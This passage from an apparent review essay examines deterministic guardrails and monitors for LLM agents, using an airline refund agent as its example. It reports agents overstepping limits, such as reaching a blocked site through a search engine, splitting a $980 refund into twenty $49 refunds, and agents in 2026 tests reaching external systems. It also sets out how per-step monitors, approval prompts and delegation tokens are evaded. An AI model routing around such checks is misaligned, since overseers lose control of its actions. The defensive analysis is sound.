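The second path is much less developed. Faroldi says general agents will respond to reasons "by construction if properly designed", but nobody has shown how to guarantee such a design. He also accepts that observers can't reliably distinguish an agent that has accepted a norm from one that merely complies with it. This is also true of people, but the law can punish them. The more practical measures he suggests for future study, such as compulsory insurance and backstop liability for developers, place duties on companies. Narrow deployment is therefore the more usable option for now.

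### When a strict guardrail amounts to a restriction

Guardrails and restrictions can have the same effect. If a rule blocks every call to `cancel_ticket`, and the agent has no other way to cancel, the airline might as well have removed the tool. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* explicitly combines the two ideas. Its designs limit the range of tasks an agent can perform, which makes it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a consequential action.

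The same reasoning applies to workflows. If the airline's rules allow 20 different calls at some point in a task, the model has a real choice. If they allow only one, the model can only fill in its arguments, much as in a fixed workflow. If those arguments also have to match values from the database, the model contributes almost nothing, and an ordinary program could do the job.

Even then, a guardrail only blocks a refund that comes before the identity check, whereas a workflow also runs the check. Removing access also protects against gaps in the rules. Without network access, Claude Code couldn't have leaked keys through the command its developers forgot to list.

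The larger difference is discretion. A guardrail can cap goodwill payments at $50, but the model still decides which passengers get one. It could turn down everyone who writes in poor English without exceeding the cap. To prevent that, the airline has to write a rule for who deserves a payment or give the decision to a person.

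## Can the requirements be written as rules, and at what cost?

A rule that caps goodwill payments at $50 is much easier to write than a rule for who deserves a payment. The case for deterministic guardrails depends on how many of a company's requirements are like the cap. Hong and colleagues investigated this in three studies. They examined what agent benchmarks require, worked out how many of those requirements a program could enforce, and then ran agents with and without the resulting checks.

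### What the benchmarks require

For the first study, they searched for papers from 2022 to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents that use tools.

| Requirements the benchmark states | General-purpose agents | Domain-specific agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 11 | 49 (61%) |
| Only vague goals | 14 | 5 | 19 (24%) |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 | 5 (6%) |
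| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 (3%) |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 (6%) |

A typical vague goal is for the agent to refuse "anything unsafe", with no definition of "unsafe". In the benchmarks with no requirements, the agent is supposed to use common sense. In AgentHarm, for example, it is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, although nobody has told it to put safety before obedience.

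Most people would agree about the passport, but the benchmarks conflict on less obvious cases. One requires an agent to ask the user every time before it shares private information, while another requires it to judge whether sharing is appropriate in the social setting. A benchmark for sales software includes two tasks that no rule could satisfy together. In one, the agent should refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified, because that would violate privacy, and in the other it should answer almost the same question.

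This study shows what researchers test, which may differ from what companies need. An airline, for example, has written conditions for refunds even if no benchmark includes such conditions. But a company that tests its agent on one of the 49 benchmarks with no stated requirements will learn little about whether the agent follows the company's own rules.

### How many requirements a program can enforce

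The second study covers the airline agent from τ²-bench, an in-car voice assistant from CAR-bench, and an assistant for electronic medical records from MedAgentBench. Hong and colleagues went through each agent's policy and removed statements that don't tell the agent what to do, such as the fact that a user's profile contains an email address. They then judged whether any of their six mechanisms could enforce each remaining requirement.

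| Agent | Statements | Actual requirements | Enforceable by rules | Share of enforceable ones that API validation covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| Medical records | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) | |

Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements needed temporal or information-flow rules, and all five of those were medical. The rest needed simple measures such as a check on a tool's arguments, a confirmation button or a fixed reply. For agents like these, a company can apparently get most of the benefit without the elaborate systems that much of the research is about.

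The 74% is probably too high for agents in general, because Hong and colleagues could only study policies that were precise enough to verify, and their first study had found that such policies are rare. They call the figure a conservative lower bound because someone might find a way to enforce more of the requirements, which is fair for these three policies but not for a typical company. The count also gives every requirement equal weight, so a rule about the format of an answer counts as much as a rule about who gets a refund.

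The medical figures are based on a policy that language models wrote, because MedAgentBench has none. GPT-5.2 produced 50 of the requirements when researchers asked it for verifiable rules. The other 38 came from an automated hazard analysis, which generated 5,138 candidates. The researchers then sampled and condensed these. Automating the process kept them from choosing rules that suited their argument, but no medical expert checked whether a hospital would want the result. Excluding the medical policy, rules could enforce 59 of the remaining 69 requirements, or 86%.

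### The requirements that resist rules

The other 33 requirements fell into four groups.

| Kind of requirement | Example | Why a program can't easily check it |
|---|---|---|
| Style | A medical assistant must stay neutral | Neutrality depends on the meaning of a whole message |
| No invented information | The agent may only pass on what the user or the tools have provided | A true sentence and an invented one can have the same form |
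| Procedure | When booking a flight, get the customer's details before the trip details | Asking a question is a message, so a check on tool calls misses it |
| Common sense | Don't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks | People can ask in countless ways |

Sometimes a company can reword such a requirement until a program can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". As code, the rule is trivial:

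```
def offer_compensation(session):
    if session.last_message != "compensation":
        return "Refused: the customer hasn't asked for compensation."
    ...
```

This version is precise, but it gives nothing to a passenger who writes "I had to pay for a hotel, what are you going to do about it?" or "Compensation, please". The agent can't explain the required wording without bringing up compensation, which the airline wanted to avoid. A button labelled "Request compensation" would be easier to use, but it also brings up compensation if every customer sees it.

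A company can also redesign the agent to enforce the booking procedure. For example, it could split the job between two agents. The second agent, which asks about the trip, would start only after the first had collected the customer's details. This is a stronger guarantee than the original sentence in the prompt, but it takes more work and makes the conversation more rigid. A customer who begins with "I need to be in Lisbon by Friday" would have to give their details before discussing the trip.

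Policies are hard to write as rules partly because people disagree about what they mean. *τ²-bench* has one of the most precise policies available, but in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators agreed only 65% to 74% of the time on whether agents had complied with the benchmark's policies. Their labels converged only after the researchers told them to consider outcomes alone. None of the automatic evaluators did better than one that always answered "compliant". A programmer who turns such a policy into code has to choose one interpretation, and may do so without noticing that there are others.

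### Violations and completed tasks

In the third study, Hong and colleagues ran the three agents with the full policy in the prompt, without guardrails and then with them. They also ran a version of the medical agent without guardrails that used the original benchmark's generic tools for sending web requests instead of eight specific ones. The last column gives the probability of at least as large a difference in completed tasks if the guardrails had no effect.

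| Agent | Tasks with a violation: without → with guardrails | Tasks completed: without → with guardrails | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% → 0% | 36% → 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% → 0% | 68% → 70% | 1.00 |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% → 0% | 59% → 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical, GPT-5, specific tools | 23% → 0% | 59% → 67% | below 0.01 |
| Medical, GPT-5, generic tools | 39% → 0% | 64% → 67% | 0.27 |
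| Medical with hostile users, specific tools | 62% → 0% | Not measured | |
| Medical with hostile users, generic tools | 78% → 0% | Not measured | |

The violation counts are zero by construction and cover only the enforceable requirements, so an agent that invented a fare or was rude to a patient would still be recorded as having zero violations.

CAR-bench's own policy score is a more independent test, because a language model judges part of it. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with guardrails, a large improvement that still left some violations.

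The rates without guardrails are more informative, though also somewhat uncertain. Some checks needed information that the original tools didn't require, such as a customer's ID, so the researchers rewound the run and asked the model to supply it. If it couldn't, they counted the run as a violation. In 10% of the airline tasks with GPT-5, they couldn't reproduce the call, so the true violation rate is between 20% and 30% by their definition.

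The missing checks in τ²-bench's tools also make violations easier than they would be at many companies. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) notes that the benchmark deliberately omits some of these checks. A real airline's booking system would probably reject some forbidden calls, so the violation rates show what can happen when a company relies on the prompt alone.

The evidence on completed tasks is encouraging but limited. With guardrails, the airline agent completed 35 of 50 tasks using GPT-5, up from 34. Using GPT-4o it completed six more, though even that could be chance. The medical improvement is clear when compared with the same eight tools, but not when compared with the generic ones. A single benchmark run cost about $80, and the researchers acknowledge that tests of this size may detect only large effects. They found no sign that guardrails reduce utility, but they could have missed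 a small loss.

They attribute the gains to the error message that a blocked call returns, which the agent can use to find an action that the policy allows. Without the guardrail, the forbidden call succeeds and the task ends with the wrong result. Some simulated customers also ask for things they aren't entitled to, so refusal is the right outcome in those tasks. This may be why simple checks avoid the loss of utility that fixed plans cause in CaMeL.

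### The work of writing rules

Writing the rules takes a modest amount of code. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turns the enforceable parts of τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom policies into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The 45 rules for 43 tools take 583 lines, about 13 lines per rule. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them.

Knowing what to write can be harder. Hong and colleagues implemented only 23 of the 34 medical requirements they had classed as enforceable. Of the other 11, one was already in the benchmark and ten needed medical knowledge the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. A hospital would have people who know this, but it would have to take them away from other work.

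Tools may need changes too. The researchers added arguments to six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical ones to supply the facts the guardrails needed. A company that buys its tools from a supplier might not be able to do this.

The work also grows with the number of tools. In a second test environment, *LEANGUARD* required reviewed descriptions of 199 tools, covering the arguments each accepts and what it changes. Agents that can run arbitrary commands have a similar problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes for its programming agent as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

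### Agents without a fixed job

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance and an analyst can check whether the code needs them. A general-purpose agent has no such code to analyse, only the user's latest request.

When the request changes from commenting on an issue to summarising it, the system could clear the agent's context and work out new permissions from scratch. This is safe, but the agent loses all the information it has gathered. If the system keeps the context, it has to choose the new permissions while the context contains text from strangers.

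Someone also has to write a policy for every request. Hong and colleagues see only two options. A model could write it, which brings back the unreliability that the rules were meant to remove, or the user could, which is impractical for most people. They conclude that companies should start with domain-specific agents. This is sensible advice for an airline, but it doesn't help people who want one assistant for their email, shopping and travel.

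### ceLLMate: from clicks to web requests

Rules about clicks make little sense for agents that operate a web browser, because a click at the same point on the screen might open an email on one page and delete it on another. Blocking a more meaningful action, such as going directly to a website, may not work either. When Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ceLLMate*, the agent found the site through a search engine and clicked on the result.

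Their solution uses the fact that clicks with consequences make the browser send a request to the website's server. These requests have a definite meaning, such as placing an order or adding a login key, however the agent triggered them. ceLLMate is a browser extension that checks them:

1. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the requests that matter for security and gives each a name, such as `ViewCart` or `PlaceOrder`.
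2. The developers or another trusted party write policies that use these names. One policy might allow `PlaceOrder` if the total is below a chosen limit.
3. When the user enters a task, a language model picks the smallest set of policies that the task requires and fills in details such as a $50 limit. It sees the request and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so an injected instruction can't influence it.
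4. The user reviews and confirms the selection.
5. The extension checks every request the agent's browser sends and blocks the ones that the policies don't allow.

Choosing policies from a menu is much easier for a model than writing rules from scratch. On 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks, the three models tested picked exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in each category. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in the details, getting 81% to 97% of 32 shopping tasks fully correct. In one error, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart.

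To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that behaved like an agent under an attacker's full control. On GitLab, a site for software projects, the scripts attempted 12 attacks, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. The active policies allowed only reading and writing issues, and the extension blocked all 12 attacks. Every attack needed a forbidden action, so the test shows that the enforcement works but doesn't measure how often real attacks would need one. Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load, depending on the size of the sitemap.

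The main burden falls on websites. The researchers wrote a sitemap for 51 GitLab operations by hand, and somebody has to update it when the site changes. Some rules are fragile because they depend on information that isn't in the request. For instance, Amazon's order total appears only on the checkout page, so the sitemap has to specify where on the page to find it, and a redesign could break the rule.

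Meng and colleagues expect websites to do this work to protect their users, as they already do with other security settings. Where a sitemap is incomplete, though, the agent is no safer than before. ceLLMate also can't interpret the continuous connections that some sites use for live updates, and it grants no permissions for a request like "purchase a coffee maker" because the user hasn't named a shop. An airline could easily support ceLLMate on its own site, but a personal assistant that visits hundreds of sites would have to wait for most of them to support it.

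### When a model writes the policy

Models make serious mistakes when they write access rules directly. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model made errors in 62.5% of the policies that should deny access when it wrote them in a single attempt. It also left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that had one, and the status condition in 44%. In a typical error, a permission for "the assigned nurse" becomes a permission for every nurse. These results are for the simple method the paper tries to improve on, so a more careful process should do better.

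The errors are dangerous because the faulty rules look fine and run without an error message. Suppose the airline lets customers cancel their own tickets if they haven't flown. If a model dropped both the ownership condition ("their own") and the status condition ("haven't flown"), the rule would still run, but it would let anyone cancel any ticket.

Palumbo and colleagues describe two checks for such translations. The first splits the written policy into numbered requirements and links each one to the rules that implement it, which reveals any requirement or rule without a counterpart. In the second, a translator that sees only the finished rule describes it in plain language, and the system compares this description with the original. The comparison should show, for example, if "their own tickets" has become "any ticket".

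Rules can still differ slightly from the policies they are meant to enforce. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, and it stopped nearly all the attacks in its tests. One successful attack added an event to the user's calendar because the compiled rule was weaker than the sentence it came from. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a model wrote a new policy for each task, and the researchers checked the policies by hand but still warn that some may be too strict and others too loose. A company can check one airline policy by hand, but not a new policy for every customer request.

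### Legitimate actions that rules block

A rule that is too strict blocks legitimate work. Two of the *LEANGUARD* rules are stricter than the policies they implement. Hong and colleagues didn't report how often their guardrails blocked a legitimate action. Their completion rates show only the net effect of the harm from these errors and the guardrails' benefits.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows a trade-off between missing tools that a rule should block and stopping tools that it should allow. Users set rules for everyday categories such as spending money or deleting things, and a language model decides which categories each tool belongs to. If a user banned a category, the system would miss 14% of the tools in it and wrongly stop 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases cut the misses to 11%, but the system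 then interrupted the user about, or blocked, 7% of the other tools. The test set included many ambiguous tools, so both error rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

Learned guardrails involve the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that the classifier in its auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of a small set of dangerous ones. If the errors were independent, an agent that made 50 harmless calls would have about an 18% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. This is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way, but retrying doesn't help if a faulty rule bans the only way to do something.

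### People who approve without reading

Many systems leave the difficult cases to a person. Progent prompts someone to approve broader permissions, Prudentia prompts users to endorse an email, and ceLLMate prompts them to confirm its choice of policies. All three depend on people reading what they approve.

People who are asked to approve an agent's actions often miss the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests in its programming agent. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company tested whether people would catch a dangerous one. Each of 1,053 paid testers was shown one clearly dangerous command during a session, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

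Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than developers at work. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little reason to be careful at the start.

Developers' own accounts are similar. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). Heavy users might both hear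 about more incidents and get more approval requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

The approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it is approving everything in the script.

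Setting rules in advance seems like a good way to reduce requests. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| How people controlled the agent | Average requests | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| They approved or denied every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
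| A model approved some actions and sent them the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| They set a rule for each of four categories | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the requests came, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. It isn't clear why. The rule-setting group had only 35 people, some of whom Yan added after the random assignment, so the exact difference is uncertain. But the study doesn't support the idea that people are safer when they write their own rules.

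Asking users for approval less often may be the most effective way to reduce fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut requests by 84%. This approach depends on someone having configured the sandbox correctly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that requests also show whether an action can be undone.

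Better information probably helps too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans an agent proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what will happen in terms people understand, as does a button labeled "Cancel Friday's flight to Lisbon".

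## Do permitted steps add up to an acceptable outcome?

A plan lets a reviewer judge a whole task, while a permission request covers only one step. Most deterministic guardrails also check one tool call at a time, so an agent can do harm through a series of actions that the rules allow individually.

### Twenty refunds of $49

Suppose the airline's agent needs a supervisor's approval for any refund above $50. A customer claims $980 for a ruined trip, and the refund tool blocks the payment. The model then finds a permitted way to help, which is to issue twenty refunds of $49. Each refund satisfies the rule, but the customer receives the full $980 without a supervisor's approval.

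This can happen without an attacker. The error messages that help an agent find a permitted action can also lead it to a way around the rule.

The airline can fix this by checking the customer's total for the day:

```
def refund(customer, amount):
    total = refunded_today(customer) + amount
    if total > 50 and not approved(customer, amount):
        return "Refused: a supervisor must approve this."
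    pay(customer, amount)
```

The first refund of $49 goes through. The second would bring the total to $98, so the tool refuses it until a supervisor approves.

Somebody still has to decide what to add up. A limit on each customer's total doesn't stop an agent that misreads a delay report and pays $49 to each of 10,000 passengers, at a cost of $490,000. A limit for the whole airline would stop it, but would also hold up legitimate refunds after a bad storm.

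*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures that a running total doesn't prevent. In one, a figure changes after the check. An insurer's policy requires any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to go to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, and the insurer automatically quotes a price for an account with $285,000 in losses. The airline's refund tool avoids this because it checks the amount immediately before paying. Checking last is harder when a case involves several figures that become final at different times.

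The other failure occurs when a rule depends on a number that earlier steps are allowed to change. An insurance application has four irregularities, and the policy requires a person to review any application with three or more. One step corrects an address, another removes a duplicate claim, and a third dismisses a small discrepancy in floor area. The count falls to one, so nobody reviews the application. Each step may have been reasonable, but together they bypassed the review, which no single step was authorized to do. Kurady and colleagues would recount the irregularities from the original documents. That would help, but the recount would need its own rule for identifying duplicates. Their cases are hypothetical, so they don't show how often this happens.

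### Two agents and one limit

The running total fails if two agents share the work and each keeps a separate total. Each can pay the customer $49, for a combined $98, without approval. With twenty agents, the payments again add up to $980.

Keeping one total in a shared database helps, but if both agents read a total of $0 before either records its refund, both refunds still go through. The software has to check the total and reserve the money in a single operation that no other agent can interrupt.

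Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, describes a shared ledger that works this way. Before an action, the ledger reserves an amount for the loss that the company probably couldn't recover afterwards. It allows the action only if

reserved + already spent + new charge ≤ budget.

If the agent cancels the action, the ledger releases the reservation.

Mohammadi tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate a total potential loss of $250,000. A rise in a supplier's prices led many agents to buy at once. With only individual limits, the agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average, but they never exceeded it with the shared ledger.

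This result follows mostly from arithmetic, since individual limits that add up to more than the company's limit can't enforce it. The simulation is more useful for assessing alternatives, such as an emergency stop that halts all the agents once losses reach the limit. The stop worked fairly well with instant information, but when the information arrived 50 time steps late, losses reached 2.2 times the limit because the agents had already placed the orders.

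The ledger has drawbacks too. It accepted only 14% of the purchases in the sudden burst, and some of those it rejected might have been good for the company. It also depends on correct estimates of loss. If someone classifies an irreversible payment as refundable, the ledger will record too small a loss and allow too many such payments.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can intervene only by stopping the program. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

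He proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a requirement that nothing bad happens, where any violation is already definite after a finite number of steps. If P is the set of acceptable runs and σ is a run outside it, there must be some step i such that

for every continuation τ, the first i steps of σ followed by τ are not in P.

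Nothing the agent does after step i can make the run acceptable again. For the rule against cancelling flown tickets, step i is the forbidden cancellation. For the daily refund limit, it is the first unapproved refund that takes the total above $50. The monitor can detect either step before the agent takes it and block it.

The twenty refunds therefore reveal a rule the airline had left out, not a basic limit of monitors. The monitor needed some memory to apply that rule. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reaches a similar conclusion for agents. A gate that checks tool calls can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping a counter for each recipient and day. It can also stop the agent from sending anything after the user has withdrawn permission. A rule against emailing personal data is harder because some model has to decide what counts as personal data.

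*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a cumulative rule on a calendar agent that was allowed to share a limited amount of a user's availability. With the small model Qwen3-30B, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guardrail and in 20 of 60 with one that compared each action with the user's purpose. A guardrail that tracked the total shared eliminated these failures and blocked no legitimate runs. The absence of failures was expected, because the guardrail enforced the same limit that the researchers used to count them. The 20 failures are more informative, because they show how little the per-action check helped. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guardrail.

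### When something has to happen

The airline also wants the agent to issue any refund owed on a cancelled ticket. This is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite run violates it, because the agent could still issue the refund at the next step.

Schneider gives the example of a seller who must provide a service after a customer pays. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing, and the monitor can't provide the service itself. Similarly, after a cancellation, the airline could block all of its agent's tools except the refund tool until the agent has used it. But if the model ends the conversation or the system crashes first, the customer still doesn't get the money.

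Adding a deadline to a rule doesn't guarantee that a monitor can enforce it. A rule that refunds must arrive within seven days is a safety property, because a violation is definite once the seventh day ends. The monitor can stop the agent, but the deadline will still pass, so a monitor can't enforce every safety property.

The airline needs software that can take actions as well as block them. Some monitors can hold back an action until the next required one arrives. Ray points out that this doesn't work for a gate that must immediately allow or refuse an irreversible payment. The gate may allow a payment whose required confirmation never follows, or refuse one that the agent was about to confirm. CaMeLoT checks the agent's plan for a refund before anything runs, but the refund can still fail later.

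A simpler solution is to take the second step away from the agent:

```
def cancel_and_refund(ticket):
    with database.transaction():
        database.cancel(ticket)
        refund_queue.add(ticket)
```

The transaction makes the database record both changes or neither. Another ordinary program then processes the queue, retries failed payments and alerts staff if one keeps failing. This doesn't guarantee that the bank will pay, but the refund no longer depends on the model keeping track of it.

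### Leaks that only a comparison reveals

Suppose the agent books hotels for stranded passengers. It may tell a hotel when a passenger needs the shuttle, but it must not reveal anything about the passenger's health. Shuttles leave at 10:00 and 11:00, and either would suit the passenger. In one run, the passenger's file contains no medical information, and the agent books the 10:00 shuttle. In another, everything is the same except that the file mentions dialysis, and the agent books the 11:00 shuttle.

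Each booking is harmless on its own, but a hotel that noticed the pattern could guess which passengers are ill. To rule out this kind of leak, the airline needs a condition on pairs of runs:

same request and same permitted information ⇒ same message to the hotel.

Computer scientists call a requirement on sets of runs a hyperproperty. A monitor that sees only one run can't check this hyperproperty exactly. Suppose it sees a booking for the 11:00 shuttle. An agent that always books that shuttle could have produced the same run, and its bookings reveal nothing, so a monitor that never blocks harmless behaviour must allow the booking. The same argument applies to every other run, so Pandey and colleagues conclude that such a monitor detects none of these leaks.

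They gave nine language models a calendar version of the problem, in which the agent's choice of meeting time depended on a confidential appointment. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked a leaking pair of runs in 30 trials, and the ninth did so in three. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17.

The usual solution for a live monitor is a conservative approximation, which is a stricter rule that prevents every leak but also blocks some harmless runs. Schneider uses the example of a program that may not send any messages after reading a file. The airline's version would look like this:

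```
def before_tool_call(tool, session):
    if tool == "message_hotel" and session.read_medical_note:
        return "Refused: the agent has read medical information."
    if tool == "read_medical_note":
        session.read_medical_note = True
    return "Allowed"
```

This is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. But once the agent has read the note, it can't book any hotel, even if the booking would have been the same without the note.

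FIDES tracks how data moves, which is less restrictive, but its guarantee doesn't cover a choice between two harmless times, because nothing from the file appears in the message.

The airline could also use one model to handle the passenger's medical needs and another, without access to the medical note, to book the hotel and shuttle from the permitted information alone. This prevents the leak without comparing runs, but the second model can't choose the later shuttle for a passenger who needs it because of dialysis. If that matters, the airline should ask the passenger which time to request.

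Finally, the airline can compare runs during testing, but a model's randomness may produce different bookings without any leak. Researchers therefore have to run both versions repeatedly and look for a statistical difference, which never gives complete certainty. Pandey and colleagues found no leak in 80 calendar runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3.7%. Their first analysis had reported a leak because their software counted a difference in wording, even though the agent had offered the same times in both versions.

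### Combining agents that are safe alone

Checks can be combined to some extent. Schneider found that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies. If one monitor stops the agent from cancelling flown tickets and another stops it from cancelling other people's tickets, the agent can't do either.

Separate rules for each agent may not guarantee what the airline wants from the whole system. Suppose a service agent can read medical notes but can't contact anyone outside the airline, while a hotel agent can contact hotels but can't read the notes. Neither can reveal a passenger's illness to a hotel on its own. But if the service agent can send messages to the hotel agent, it could pass on details from the notes, which the hotel agent could then send to a hotel.

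*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal version of this problem, with two agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe as a system. It also points out that a group of agents can be treated as one larger agent. If the airline runs both agents, it could therefore apply its rules to their combined tools, messages and data. For example, a label on the medical note could stay with the information when the service agent passes it on.

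That is much harder when the agents belong to different companies. In the policy brief *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren notes that each provider sees only its own part of an interaction. The airline can't inspect a hotel's agent or a passenger's shopping agent, and none of the three companies can test its agent with every possible partner. Draft EU guidelines from May 2026 would treat connected agents that share a high-risk purpose as a single system, but Nugteren says they don't cover risks that emerge between agents under separate control.

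The brief cites an experiment in which a combination of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. These are old models, and the original paper was about people deliberately misusing combinations of models. The experiment shows that a combination can be much less safe than its parts, but not how often ordinary cooperation between agents goes wrong.

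Most of the broader literature agrees that protecting individual components or steps isn't enough. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that compliance by each component doesn't guarantee control over a network of models. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent systems, finds that security depends on how far an attacker's influence can spread and what authority it can reach. It also cautions that a weakness found in a benchmark may not be common in deployed systems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods, concludes that runtime monitors best combine practicality with demonstrated benefit. But it says their guarantees cover only one step or a few, and that no current system reliably connects the safety of actions with the safety of whole tasks at scale.

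Engineers can make some progress with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part of a system guarantees something if certain assumptions hold. The airline's login system could guarantee the customer's identity, assuming nobody has stolen the password. The cancellation tool could guarantee that customers cancel only their own tickets, assuming the login system has identified them correctly. The two guarantees can be combined because the first establishes what the second assumes.

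*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes this approach for agents, with separate layers to check the user's intentions and the policy, the state of the environment, and whether the system can carry out the action safely. This is sensible because the relevant facts become available at different stages. However, the guarantee for the whole task can't be stronger than its assumptions, and one of the hardest to verify is that the agent has understood what the user wants.

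### Delegated authority

Agents often pass part of their authority to other agents, which can accidentally increase a budget. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegation, an agent can give another a signed token with a spending limit. The limit applies to each use of the token, because the program that checks it doesn't keep track of past spending. The protocol leaves tracking the total to the system that runs the agents. If the airline's service agent gave a refunds agent a token for $49 and no other system tracked the total, the refunds agent could use it twenty times.

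*Concordat* (2026) describes software that lets one agent give part of its budget to another and subtracts that amount from the first agent's budget. If the service agent has $200 and gives $50 to the refunds agent, it has $150 left. However many times the agents divide the budget, the parts can't add up to more than $200.

An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with a $200 budget could have raised it to $300 by giving another agent −$100. It also allowed agents to continue after they had spent their dollar budget. The developers fixed both problems in the next version, but a company that had relied on the earlier one would have had a deterministic limit that didn't work.

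Signatures can show who authorised an action, but not whether the stated reason for it is true. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested signed authorisations between agents in synthetic tasks. Software can reject every invalid signature if it checks every protected action. But an attacker who controls an agent with a valid key can sign a false statement that satisfies the policy. For example, the airline's refunds agent might receive a properly signed claim that a supervisor has approved a payment that no supervisor has seen.

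### When the boundary itself fails

All of these guarantees depend on complete mediation, meaning that every relevant action goes through the check. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that checking only an agent's tool calls can leave gaps, because agents lack the clear layers at which an operating system normally enforces its rules.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect, and conclude that five of them avoid every type of control they studied except one in the core of the operating system. They tested only four routes and worked out the rest from the designs. A control in the operating system's core has access to file names and network addresses but not to the meaning of a tool call. It could block a connection to an unknown server, but it couldn't easily distinguish a customer's first refund from their twentieth. The airline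 would need checks both in the operating system and on the tool calls.

A check can also cover every action and still apply the wrong rule. If the airline meant to limit refunds per customer but the check limits them per booking, a customer with twenty bookings can still receive $980. People can make this kind of mistake in a settings file without changing any code.

In 2026, agents from several AI developers reached external systems during tests that the developers had misconfigured. The agents' training didn't keep them within the intended limits, which is a reason to have limits outside the model. But these developers had far more expertise than a typical airline and still set those limits up incorrectly, so a company shouldn't assume that its own limits will work just because they don't depend on a model.

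Before each test run, Toyoda and colleagues' software attempts an action that the rules should block, and it continues only if the control refuses the action and records the refusal. The airline could do the same whenever someone changes its tools or policy, by using a test account to request the refund that would take a customer over the limit.

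## Does a rule layer restore accountability and explanation?

A guardrail that records each refusal produces evidence that a customer, an auditor or a court can use later. Deterministic guardrails might therefore make an agent's actions easier to explain and make it clearer who is responsible for them.

### A record of one refusal

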